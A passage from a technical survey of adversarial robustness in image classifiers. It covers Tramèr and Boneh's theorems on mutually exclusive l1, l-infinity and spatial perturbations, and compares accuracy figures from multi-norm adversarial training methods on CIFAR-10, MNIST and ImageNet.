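5. Each adversary may have a more damaging perturbation available than the one used here, so the classifier's two robust accuracies add up to at most 1. The two risks therefore add up to at least 1, and their average is at least 1/2.

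Because neither attack depends on the classifier, the result holds for any function, including linear rules and neural networks, and more training data would not help.

Mixtures of features A and B show the trade-off in numbers. Suppose that a classifier computes c·x₀ plus the sum of the weak coordinates divided by 100, and answers with the sign of the result. The constant c sets how much the strong coordinate counts. With p₀ = 1, d = 10,000 and α = 2, the error rates are:

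| Classifier | ℓ∞, radius 0.04 | ℓ1, radius 2 | Average risk | Union risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate only | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Mixture, c = 3 | 18.9% | 84.1% | 51.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixture, c = 2 | 53.2% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixture, c = 1 | 85.1% | 15.9% | 50.5% | 85.1% |
| Weak coordinates only | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% | 97.7% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Changing c moves errors from one adversary to the other without bringing the average below 50%.

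The theorem concerns classifiers, but the same argument works for features. If a and b are instead the feature's average values on the two kinds of attacked input, its worst-case correlation with the label is at most (a − b)/2 under ℓ∞ and at most (b − a)/2 under ℓ1. These bounds add up to zero, so at most one of the correlations can be positive. Therefore, no feature is robust under both threat models on this distribution and at these radii. This is a stronger result than A and B being robust under different threat models.

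### Other pairs of norms

Tramèr and Boneh note that the analysis extends to any pair of dual norms ℓp and ℓq, where p is below 2 and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Reversing the strong coordinate takes a change of size 2 in every norm. Reversing the d weak coordinates takes a change of 2η in each, which has an ℓq size of 2α·d^(1/q − 1/2). This size shrinks as d grows if q is above 2 and grows if q is below 2. In the running example it is 0.04 in ℓ∞, 0.4 in ℓ4, 4 in ℓ2, 40 in ℓ4/3 and 400 in ℓ1. Robustness to an ℓ4 adversary with radius 0.4 therefore excludes robustness to an ℓ4/3 adversary with radius 2, and vice versa, like the original pair.

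The proof doesn't use duality itself. It only needs one adversary who can afford to reverse the strong coordinate and another who can afford to reverse the weak ones. This means that ℓ∞ and ℓ2 can exclude each other too. With d = 10,000 and α = 5, for instance, an ℓ2 adversary with radius 2 defeats the strong coordinate but causes only about 0.1% errors in a classifier that sums the weak ones. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.1 defeats that sum but cannot reverse the strong coordinate. Each adversary is easy to resist alone, and no classifier beats guessing on average over the two. (Tramèr and Boneh also prove a slightly weaker limit for ℓ∞ noise paired with small rotations and translations.)

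### How much depends on the radii

Larger radii only help the adversaries, so the theorem also holds for any radii above 2η and 2. It can fail at smaller radii. In the running example, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 is below feature B's critical radius, so B is robust under both adversaries. If the ℓ1 radius is below 1 instead, A is robust under both.

An appendix to the paper covers a case in between. It sets the ℓ∞ radius at 1.5η and the ℓ1 radius at 3, with α = 2, p₀ of about 0.977 and at least 200 weak coordinates. Feature A still fails under ℓ1 and feature B still fails under ℓ∞. Yet Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier that withstands the union of the two threat models on most inputs. It answers with the sign of

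3·sign(x₀) + (2/√d)·(x₁ + … + x_d).

This classifier is non-linear because it uses only the sign of x₀. However far the ℓ1 adversary pushes x₀, it can lower the first term by at most 6, from 3 to −3, and the rest of its budget has little effect on the weak coordinates. The second term has a mean of 4 times the label and a standard deviation of 2, and the ℓ∞ adversary can shift it by 6 toward the wrong label. Under either attack, the classifier stays right if the second term, multiplied by the label, was above about 3 before the attack. The two attacks therefore succeed on nearly the same inputs, so the union risk is hardly higher than the two single risks.

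Tramèr and Boneh calculate that this union risk is at most 35%. They have the ℓ1 adversary use 2 units on x₀, but just over 1 unit is enough to change the sign of x₀, and the adversary can use nearly 2 on the weak coordinates. The corrected risk is about 37.5% with 200 weak coordinates and about 33% with 10,000. Both are well below the 50% risk of guessing, so their conclusion still holds.

The classifier's output is also a feature, and with 10,000 weak coordinates its worst-case correlation with the label under the union of the two threat models is about 0.34. So for some data and radii, A and B are each robust under only one of the threat models, and a third feature is robust under both. A difference between the robust features under two threat models therefore doesn't prove that no feature is robust under both.

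No linear feature could do this at the same radii. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an adversary who combines the two kinds of perturbation, using a fraction of each budget so that the fractions add up to one. This adversary can set x₀ to 0 with a third of the ℓ1 budget and shift the mean of every weak coordinate to 0 with two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget. The resulting input contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A linear classifier is as robust to the convex hull of two balls as to their union, and the convex hull contains this combination, so no linear classifier beats guessing against the union. This example supports Göpfert and colleagues' warning that linear classifiers are not sufficient for understanding adversarial robustness in general.

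### Two earlier trade-offs

Tramèr and Boneh cite two earlier results on conflicts between norms. Both show that the best defence against one norm differs from the best defence against another, which is a weaker result than mutual exclusion.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied non-linear boundaries between two classes that lie on concentric spheres. For each norm, they considered the boundary whose points are equally far from both classes. Under ℓ2 this is the sphere halfway between the two, but under ℓ∞ it runs much closer to the inner sphere in places. To find one such point, they placed a cube so that it touched the top of the inner sphere and enlarged it until its corners reached the outer one. The cube's centre is then on the ℓ∞ boundary. In many dimensions a cube's corners are far from its centre, so they reach the outer sphere while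 the cube is still small. With radii of 1 and 2 in 1,000 dimensions, their formula gives a centre only 0.053 from the inner sphere, compared with 0.5 for the halfway sphere. Near that point, an ℓ2 adversary could therefore fool a classifier that learned the ℓ∞ boundary with about a tenth of the perturbation needed against the ℓ2 boundary.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. The spheres don't fully support this under their definition of robustness, which is the smallest distance from the data to the boundary. In ℓ∞, the two spheres are closest along the diagonals, where the gap is 1/√1000, or about 0.032, so any boundary between them must come within 0.016 of one of them. The halfway sphere keeps that distance from both, because an ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.016 has an ℓ2 length below 0.5 and so cannot reach it. The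 halfway sphere is therefore optimal in both norms. The example does show that a boundary chosen for ℓ∞ can be needlessly weak under ℓ2, but one boundary can serve both norms here. Garg and colleagues built a classifier for concentric spheres that made almost no errors on unmodified inputs or on inputs perturbed within a radius of one-eighth of the gap.

The other result, in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017), builds on a 2009 theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. Under mild conditions, training a linear classifier against worst-case perturbations of its training data is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of its weights. For an ℓ1 adversary, the penalty is on the largest absolute weight, which tends to make the weights equal, as in feature B. For an ℓ∞ adversary, it is on the sum of the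 absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero, as in feature A. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) covers the related case of data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. There, the most robust classifier for a norm is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm, given a fixed margin.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on a spam filter that used the presence or absence of 200 words, and on a detector of malicious PDF files. In both cases the attacker tried to change as few input numbers as possible, which corresponds to ℓ1. The classifier with the penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly. They also proposed a mixture of the two penalties, which kept many weights at zero and still gave reasonable security. They did not test an ℓ∞ attacker, so the experiments support the advice about ℓ1 but don't measure the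 conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their theory also doesn't set a limit on what a compromise can achieve and, unlike Theorem 1, doesn't cover non-linear classifiers.

*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) makes a still weaker argument. It notes that a classifier proven robust inside an ℓ∞ ball has no guarantee against ℓ2 perturbations outside that ball, and concludes that such a defence is unlikely to work against ℓ2 attacks. But the classifier could resist those attacks without a guarantee. Ruling this out requires a proof that holds for every classifier, such as the proof of Theorem 1.

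### From the distribution to images

Tramèr and Boneh describe distributions like theirs as "much simpler than real-world data" and say that such distributions need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics of the data, and that these statistics share some properties with the simple distributions.

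The proof depends on two properties that images may well lack. First, the weak coordinates of the two classes differ only by a small, uniform shift, so an adversary who makes that shift turns one class exactly into the other. Pictures of cats and dogs do not differ by a fixed small change to each pixel. Second, the strong and weak coordinates contain all the information about the label, and each adversary can reverse one of the two. If the input also included a number equal to five times the label, features A and B would be just as fragile, but neither adversary could change the new number's sign, so a classifier that used it alone would make no errors against either.

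Experiments suggest that real images contain some information of this sort. The best CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained had a union accuracy of 61.1% against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, where guessing would give 10%.

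## Measured trade-offs between norms in trained networks

The union accuracy of 61.1% is lower than the accuracy of separate networks that each face only one norm. The gap measures how much the norms conflict in practice.

### ℓ∞ against ℓ1 on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh trained wide residual networks, a common design for image recognition, against an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 4/255, an ℓ1 adversary with radius 2000/255 (about 7.8), or both. To train against both, they attacked each training image under each norm, then trained either on the version that raised the loss more (the "max" strategy) or on both versions (the "avg" strategy).

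They also needed a better ℓ1 attack. The standard ℓ1 version of projected gradient descent changes one input number per step, which is too slow for training. Their attack, SLIDE, changes a chosen share of the numbers at once, those with the largest gradients. When they kept this share fixed during training, the network overfitted and did not become robust to ℓ1 attacks in general, so they varied the share at random. They then attacked 1,000 test images:

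| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ∞, radius 4/255 | ℓ1, radius 7.8 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained network lost most of its accuracy to the ℓ1 adversary, so it must have relied heavily on features that are robust under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ1. The reverse effect was much weaker, as the ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞.

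Without a trade-off, one network could match the best result under each norm, and its union accuracy could be as high as the lower of those results, 66.2%. The best jointly trained network was 5.1 points short. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks mostly succeeded on the same images. The "max" network withstood ℓ1 attacks on 62.5% of images and both attacks on 61.1%, so only 1.4% of images withstood the ℓ1 attacks but not the ℓ∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that, for most images, the network is robust either to both kinds of perturbation or to neither. They suggest that some images are inherently easier to classify robustly, whatever the norm.

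When the adversary could also combine scaled-down ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on the same image, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. A linear classifier would lose no accuracy, so the small drop fits the idea that the network is close to linear around each image.

### Apparent robustness on MNIST

On MNIST, the perturbation radii were 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. Networks trained against a single norm kept 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy, respectively, under that norm. Without a trade-off, a single network could therefore reach 71.8% when the attacker may use any of the three norms. The best jointly trained network reached 52.4%, which is 19.4 points lower.

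The way the ℓ∞-trained network resists attacks explains part of this gap. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (background) or 1 (ink). Tramèr and Boneh inspected the network's first layer and found that all but three of its filters had very small weights. The remaining three act as thresholds, computing either max(0, a·(x − 0.3)) or max(0, a·(x − 0.7)), where x is a pixel's value and a is a positive constant. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.3 can raise a background pixel no higher than 0.3 and lower an ink pixel no lower than 0.7, so it cannot move either kind of pixel across a threshold.

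Thresholds help little against the ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversaries, because an ℓ1 budget of 10 is enough to turn ten background pixels fully into ink, and an ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough for four. The network still seemed to withstand both. It kept 66.9% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack SLIDE and 78.1% under ℓ2 projected gradient descent, where the network trained against ℓ2 kept 74.7%.

Both of these attacks use gradients to decide which pixels to change. The threshold filters output zero while a background pixel is below 0.3, so the gradient through them is zero and gives no information about which pixels would do damage if raised further. This is called gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh also used attacks that ignore gradients and rely only on the network's predictions. These reduced accuracy to 15.0% under ℓ1 and 14.0% under ℓ2. All attacks combined reduced it to 12.1% and 11.3%, compared with 12.4% and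 8.5% for a network with no defence.

A feature can pass as robust under ℓ1 because the attack that tests it depends on gradients. Joint training has the same problem because it uses gradient attacks to produce its training images. A network can make those attacks fail by learning thresholds, which lowers its training loss without making it robust. The ℓ∞-trained network even had a lower training loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. Both jointly trained networks also learned thresholds, so the 19.4-point gap on MNIST reflects a failure of the training procedure as well as any real conflict between the norms. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending methods that prove robustness, but they expect both to require a lot of computation.

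### Smaller radii, smaller conflicts

In their 2019 paper on provable robustness, Croce and Hein used smaller radii, which on CIFAR-10 were 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ1. In this setting, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks on normally trained networks produced entirely separate adversarial examples on all four of their datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ ball did contain every ℓ2 adversarial example on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 16% of them on CIFAR-10.

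Attacks on adversarially trained networks show that a norm often doesn't need its own defence at the radii tested. The table gives the networks' accuracy under the strongest attacks tried.

| Dataset | ℓ∞-trained, under ℓ∞ | ℓ∞-trained, under ℓ1 | ℓ∞-trained, union | Jointly trained, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.3% | 98.2% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74.6% | 81.0% | 73.7% | 70.4% |
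| Traffic signs | 68.3% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.5% | 60.4% | 47.5% | 42.9% |

On three of the four datasets, training against ℓ∞ alone was at least as good as training against all three norms. These networks withstood many ℓ1 perturbations that were outside the ℓ∞ ball and that they had never met in training. Adversarial examples can therefore lie in different places and still exploit the same features. Only the traffic signs show a conflict like the one that Tramèr and Boneh found. (The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, and larger ones might behave differently.)

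Croce and Hein were mainly interested in guarantees. Their attacks failed on many images for which they could not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, and on CIFAR-10 the ℓ∞-trained network had no provable accuracy under the union. They therefore proposed MMR-Universal, a training penalty for piecewise-linear networks. Such a network is exactly linear in a region around each image, and the penalty pushes the edges of this region and the decision boundary away from the image in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance. Their convex-hull result for linear classifiers extends the guarantees to the norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The trained network was provably correct on at least 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images under the union, but its accuracy on unmodified images was only 53.0%.

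### Training against several norms

Later work mostly uses larger radii on CIFAR-10: 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, compared five methods of joint training at these radii:

- *MAX* and *AVG* are Tramèr and Boneh's two strategies, applied to three norms. They take about three times as long as training against one norm.
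- *MSD*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), merges the three attacks into one. At each step it computes the best next move under each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. It takes about twice as long as single-norm training.
- *SAT*, by Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), picks one of the three norms at random for each batch of images.
- *E-AT*, Croce and Hein's own method, picks only between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and favours the norm under which the network currently makes more errors.

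They trained the same small residual network, PreAct ResNet-18, from scratch with each method, and averaged the results of three runs:

| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
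| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Without a trade-off, union accuracy could reach 48.1%, and the MAX network falls 4.1 points short of that. This gap doesn't reflect the full conflict between the norms. Compared with networks trained against a single norm, the MAX network is 2.4 points worse under ℓ∞, 2.7 points worse under ℓ2 and 10.9 points worse under ℓ1. The large ℓ1 loss has little effect on union accuracy because many of the affected images would have failed under ℓ∞ anyway.

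E-AT reaches almost the same ℓ2 accuracy as the other methods without any ℓ2 attacks in training. Croce and Hein expected this from their convex-hull result, which gives a linear classifier an ℓ2 radius of about 0.6 at the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii used here, above their target of 0.5. To test this in networks, they varied the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii together while keeping the predicted ℓ2 radius at about 0.6, and the ℓ2 robustness hardly changed. In MAX training, the ℓ2 attack was almost never the most harmful of the three. In practice, the conflict at these radii is between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

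Ilyas and colleagues built their robustified dataset with an ℓ2-trained network, and the row for ℓ2 training helps predict whether standard training on that dataset also gives robustness in other norms. It should give a little, up to the ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255 that an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers. Very little should remain at 8/255, because full ℓ2 adversarial training leaves only 27.3% accuracy there, and the network trained on robustified images kept less than a third of its source network's accuracy even under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. Attacking that network under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 would test this prediction.

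Croce and Hein also converted networks from robustness in one norm to another by fine-tuning, or briefly training an existing network further. They trained a very large ℓ∞-trained network against ℓ1 for three epochs, or passes through the training images. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. The speed of the conversion suggests that the network already had much of what ℓ1 robustness requires. A normally trained network did not, since after three epochs of E-AT fine-tuning it was well behind the converted robust networks in both union accuracy and accuracy on unmodified images. The loss of nearly half the ℓ∞ accuracy suggests that ℓ1 training also moved the network away from some features useful only for ℓ∞ robustness.

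### The highest union accuracies

Fine-tuning the same large network with E-AT for three epochs gave a union accuracy of 51.2%, which Croce and Hein called the best reported figure at the time. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, had reported 47% for MSD as the best result at nearly identical radii. MSD reached 47% when trained with 50 attack steps, and 43.9% in Croce and Hein's comparison, which used 10 steps for every method.

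Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, raised the figure to 53.3% at the same radii, also by fine-tuning. They noticed that an ℓ∞-trained network lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness after a single epoch of training on ℓ1 examples. To limit this loss, they take the images that the network still classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attack and penalise differences between its outputs on the ℓ1-attacked and ℓ∞-attacked versions. They also compare, layer by layer, the weight changes that ordinary and adversarial training would make, and add the useful part of the ordinary change to the adversarial one. With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, they reached 44.6%, only 0.6 points above MAX's result in Croce and Hein's comparison.

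Two papers from 2026 report improvements in other settings, so neither replaces the 53.3%:

- *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the second-order statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's method, and claims the best union accuracy for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii. One set is 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, and the other is 8/255, 1.5 and 12. By the convex-hull formula, robustness under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ guarantees a linear classifier an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.3 in the first set and 0.6 in the second. Training against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ alone would therefore not be expected to cover ℓ2 in either.
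- *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, in which the network sends each image to a suitable combination of sub-networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its union accuracy was 18.23%, against 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet it was 39.65%, against 35.84% for MSD.

Comparing results measured at different radii can be misleading. Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1% is higher than Jiang and Singh's 53.3%, but it covers only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, at half and about two-thirds of Jiang and Singh's radii. On ImageNet, Patil and colleagues reached 32% with a ResNet-50 at radii of 2/255, 2 and 72 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. Croce and Hein's best ResNet-50 reached 23.1% at the same ℓ2 radius but larger ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii of 4/255 and 255. Jiang and Singh report 29.1% as their best ImageNet result.

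Accuracy under ℓ∞ alone is a poor guide to accuracy under several norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Their worst-case accuracy over several norms was on average 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and ℓ∞-trained models were consistently weakest under ℓ1.

### Different features or limited training

A jointly trained network could fall short for either of two reasons. Robustness under ℓ1 and under ℓ∞ may require partly different features, as in the theorem on mutually exclusive perturbations. Or suitable common features may exist, but training with current networks, datasets and methods fails to find them.

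Network size doesn't seem to be the main limit in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, because both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images and fell short only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to find features robust to both attacks. There may be too few such features, or the training set may have been too small to reveal them.

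If the shortfall came only from limited data and network size, it should shrink as both increase. Croce and Hein's fine-tuning results allow a rough test. They took six networks of different strength, all already trained against ℓ∞, and fine-tuned each with E-AT for three epochs. The shortfall in this table is each network's original ℓ∞ accuracy minus its union accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Network | Extra training data | ℓ∞ accuracy before | Union accuracy after | Shortfall |
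|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | No | 48.1% | 42.2% | 5.9 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 50.9% | 43.4% | 7.5 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | No | 56.6% | 46.2% | 10.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, first version | Yes | 59.1% | 48.7% | 10.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, second version | Yes | 62.9% | 50.1% | 12.8 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 65.6% | 51.2% | 14.4 |

Better networks and more data raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 17.5 points but union accuracy by only 9, so the gap between them grew from 5.9 to 14.4 points. This supports the view that some of what the stronger networks learn is useful under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ1. The test is imperfect because the single-norm networks were fully trained, while the joint ones were fine-tuned for only three epochs, too few for the networks with extra data to see all of it. Extending fine-tuning to 15 epochs raised the smallest network's union accuracy from 42.2% to 43.2%, but the larger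 ones might gain more.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) varied the number of training images from 1,000 to 10,000 in small experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With more data, joint training against all three norms gave lower error on both unmodified and attacked images. The limited-data explanation depends on more data helping joint training more than it helps training against one norm, and the experiments don't show whether it does.

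Patil and colleagues found evidence that the norms share features. They proposed that attacks in different norms push an image in similar directions if the decision boundary near it is nearly flat, but not if it is strongly curved. Since earlier studies had found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, they compared a normally trained ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞-trained one on CIFAR-10. For each network, they computed perpendicular directions from the ℓ2 perturbations and ordered them by how much of those perturbations lies along each. They then measured how much of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations lies along each direction. In the normal network, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations were spread over almost all of about 3,000 directions. In the ℓ∞-trained network, the perturbations in all three norms lay mostly within the first 250.

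This suggests that, after ℓ∞ training, all three adversaries attack roughly the same features. But this overlap does not make the network robust to all three. In Croce and Hein's tests, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 had only 6.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. A network can resist one adversary but not another along the same direction, because each norm sets a different limit on how far the adversary can push the input.

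Patil and colleagues also used this finding to improve training. Their method, SNAP, adds random noise to each image, with more noise on the pixels that ℓ2 attacks tend to change most, and averages the network's answers over the noise. The network still trains only on ℓ∞ attacks. SNAP raised the union accuracy of four ℓ∞ training methods by 14 to 20 percentage points, from a baseline of roughly 15% to 20%. Much of the failure of ℓ∞-trained networks under other norms is therefore avoidable and doesn't reflect a lack of suitable features in the data.

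Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, attribute more of the trade-off to training. They fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network for three epochs against one attack after another, and recorded how each round changed its accuracy under the other attacks. Their 21 attacks include the three norms and many changes that no norm describes, such as fog and blur. Training against ℓp attacks improved robustness to most of the other changes, but training against most of those tended to reduce ℓp robustness. The gains and losses added up to −0.355, a net loss.

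To explain the loss, they consider a network that trains against attack p and then against attack q. Let R be the average of its risks under the two attacks, and Δθ the change in its weights during the second round. They derive the approximate bound

change in R ≲ −‖∇R‖·‖Δθ‖·cos ψ + ½·λ·‖Δθ‖²,

where ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the risk under q, and λ is the largest curvature of R. The first term is the gain from moving in a helpful direction, and the second is the cost of moving too far. If ψ is below 90 degrees, the bound guarantees a lower average risk as long as ‖Δθ‖ is less than 2‖∇R‖·cos ψ/λ. Wang and colleagues conclude that excessive change in the weights is the main cause of the loss. This would make it a problem of training, which smaller or better-chosen steps could reduce. But they also trace the excessive change to conflicts between the gradients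 for different attacks, so their account doesn't exclude a conflict between features. The bound describes what happens along the way, and says nothing about how robust the best possible network would be.

The evidence supports a mixture of the two explanations. Poor training clearly accounts for some of the shortfall, especially on MNIST. It probably doesn't account for all of it on CIFAR-10, where several methods designed for joint training ended within a few points of each other and the shortfall was larger for stronger networks. At the usual radii, many features are robust under both ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but some of the features that help most under one norm appear to be non-robust under the other. A clearer answer would require full joint and single-norm training on steadily larger datasets to see whether the shortfall closes.

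## Rotations, translations and other changes that no norm describes

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms all compare two images pixel by pixel. A photograph tilted by a few degrees still shows the same thing, but most of its pixels now hold a neighbour's old value, so the change is large in all three norms. Small rotations, translations and warps, called spatial perturbations, need their own threat model, and a feature that is robust under a norm may be non-robust under that threat model.

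### Why a small shift is a large perturbation

Suppose a handwritten digit contains a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. This change has size 1 in ℓ∞, about 6.3 in ℓ2 and 40 in ℓ1. Tramèr and Boneh used radii of 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST, so the shifted stroke lies well outside all three balls, although anyone would read the digit the same way.

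In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) scaled, rotated and translated every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured how far each result was from its original in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. None of the transformed images was close enough to count as a valid perturbation under the ℓp threat models, although a rotation by a tiny fraction of a degree would count, because the image changes gradually with the angle. A guarantee for an ℓp ball therefore does not cover rotations of ordinary size.

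The most common spatial threat model comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. The adversary picks an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. With positions measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

(u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu, u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv).

The angle can be at most 30 degrees, and each shift at most about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Black pixels fill the empty corners. The adversary thus controls three numbers, whereas an ℓ∞ adversary on CIFAR-10 controls 3,072.

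The size of the resulting pixel change depends on the image, since a tilt that greatly changes a busy picture leaves a blank one unchanged. The definition of a robust feature allows for this because the set Δ(x) can vary with x. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines a threat model as a function that assigns to each input x a set of inputs containing x. This definition uses no norm or distance.

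### Features that depend on position

Suppose images with label +1 contain the stroke and images with label −1 are blank. Let one feature be the value of a single pixel on the stroke. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.3 can lower a white pixel only to 0.7 and raise a black one only to 0.3, so this feature is robust under ℓ∞. Shifting the image by two pixels moves the stroke off that pixel, which is then black in both classes. The feature no longer correlates with the label, so it is non-robust under spatial perturbations.

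Another feature adds up all 784 pixel values. The total is 40 for an image with the stroke and 0 for a blank image. A shift doesn't change the total as long as the stroke stays inside the frame, so this feature is robust under spatial perturbations. But the ℓ∞ adversary can add 0.3 to every pixel of a blank image and raise its total to 235, so the feature is non-robust under ℓ∞.

For linear features, this conflict is unavoidable. If a linear feature has the same value for every circular shift of an image (one in which pixels that leave at one edge come back at the opposite edge), it must give every pixel the same weight, so it can depend only on the image's average brightness. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the margin of a shift-invariant linear classifier depends only on this average. By the dual-norm formula, the ℓ∞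 critical radius of such a feature is half the difference between the two classes' average brightness. In the stroke example that is 20/784, or about 0.026. (It rises to about 0.049 if the perturbed image must have valid pixel values.)

A non-linear feature can be robust under both threat models here. One example is the highest average brightness among all 20-by-2 windows of the image. Shifts don't affect it, and an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.3 cannot bring the stroke below 0.7 or a blank window above 0.3. This works because the stroke is still recognisable after it has moved, which is not true of the data in the next result.

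### Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 uses nearly the same data as their theorem on ℓ1 and ℓ∞, with one strong coordinate x₀ and d weak ones. The coordinates now form a grid, like pixels, and x₀ is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation 1/α instead of exactly 1 or −1. Because the weak coordinates are interchangeable, a rotation or translation can help the attacker only by moving x₀. The theorem models either change as a rearrangement that sends x₀ to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

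The theorem pairs this adversary with the ℓ∞ adversary of Theorem 1, whose radius is 2η. Every classifier has an average risk of at least 1/2 − O(1/√N) against the two. This bound approaches 1/2, the risk of guessing, as the spatial adversary gains more positions.

The proof goes as follows:

1. The ℓ∞ adversary makes the weak coordinates point to the wrong label, as in Theorem 1.
2. The spatial adversary cannot change the value of x₀, but it can hide it by exchanging it with a number at one of the N positions, chosen at random. Weak coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, so a value near 1 or −1 does not stand out among them. The result differs from an input with only weak coordinates by an amount of order 1/√N, measured by total variation (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event).
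3. Hiding works equally well on an imagined input whose weak coordinates point to the right label and whose strong coordinate points to the wrong one. After hiding, this input and the real one have nearly the same distribution.
4. The adversary can therefore hide x₀ and then run the hiding step in reverse, as if it had started from the imagined input. In effect, it finds a nearby number that could pass for the strong coordinate of the wrong class and puts it where x₀ used to be.
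5. The outcome is nearly the same as reversing x₀, which is what the ℓ1 adversary did in Theorem 1. An input of one class after the spatial attack is almost indistinguishable from an input of the other class after the ℓ∞ attack, so a classifier's two robust accuracies add up to little more than 1.

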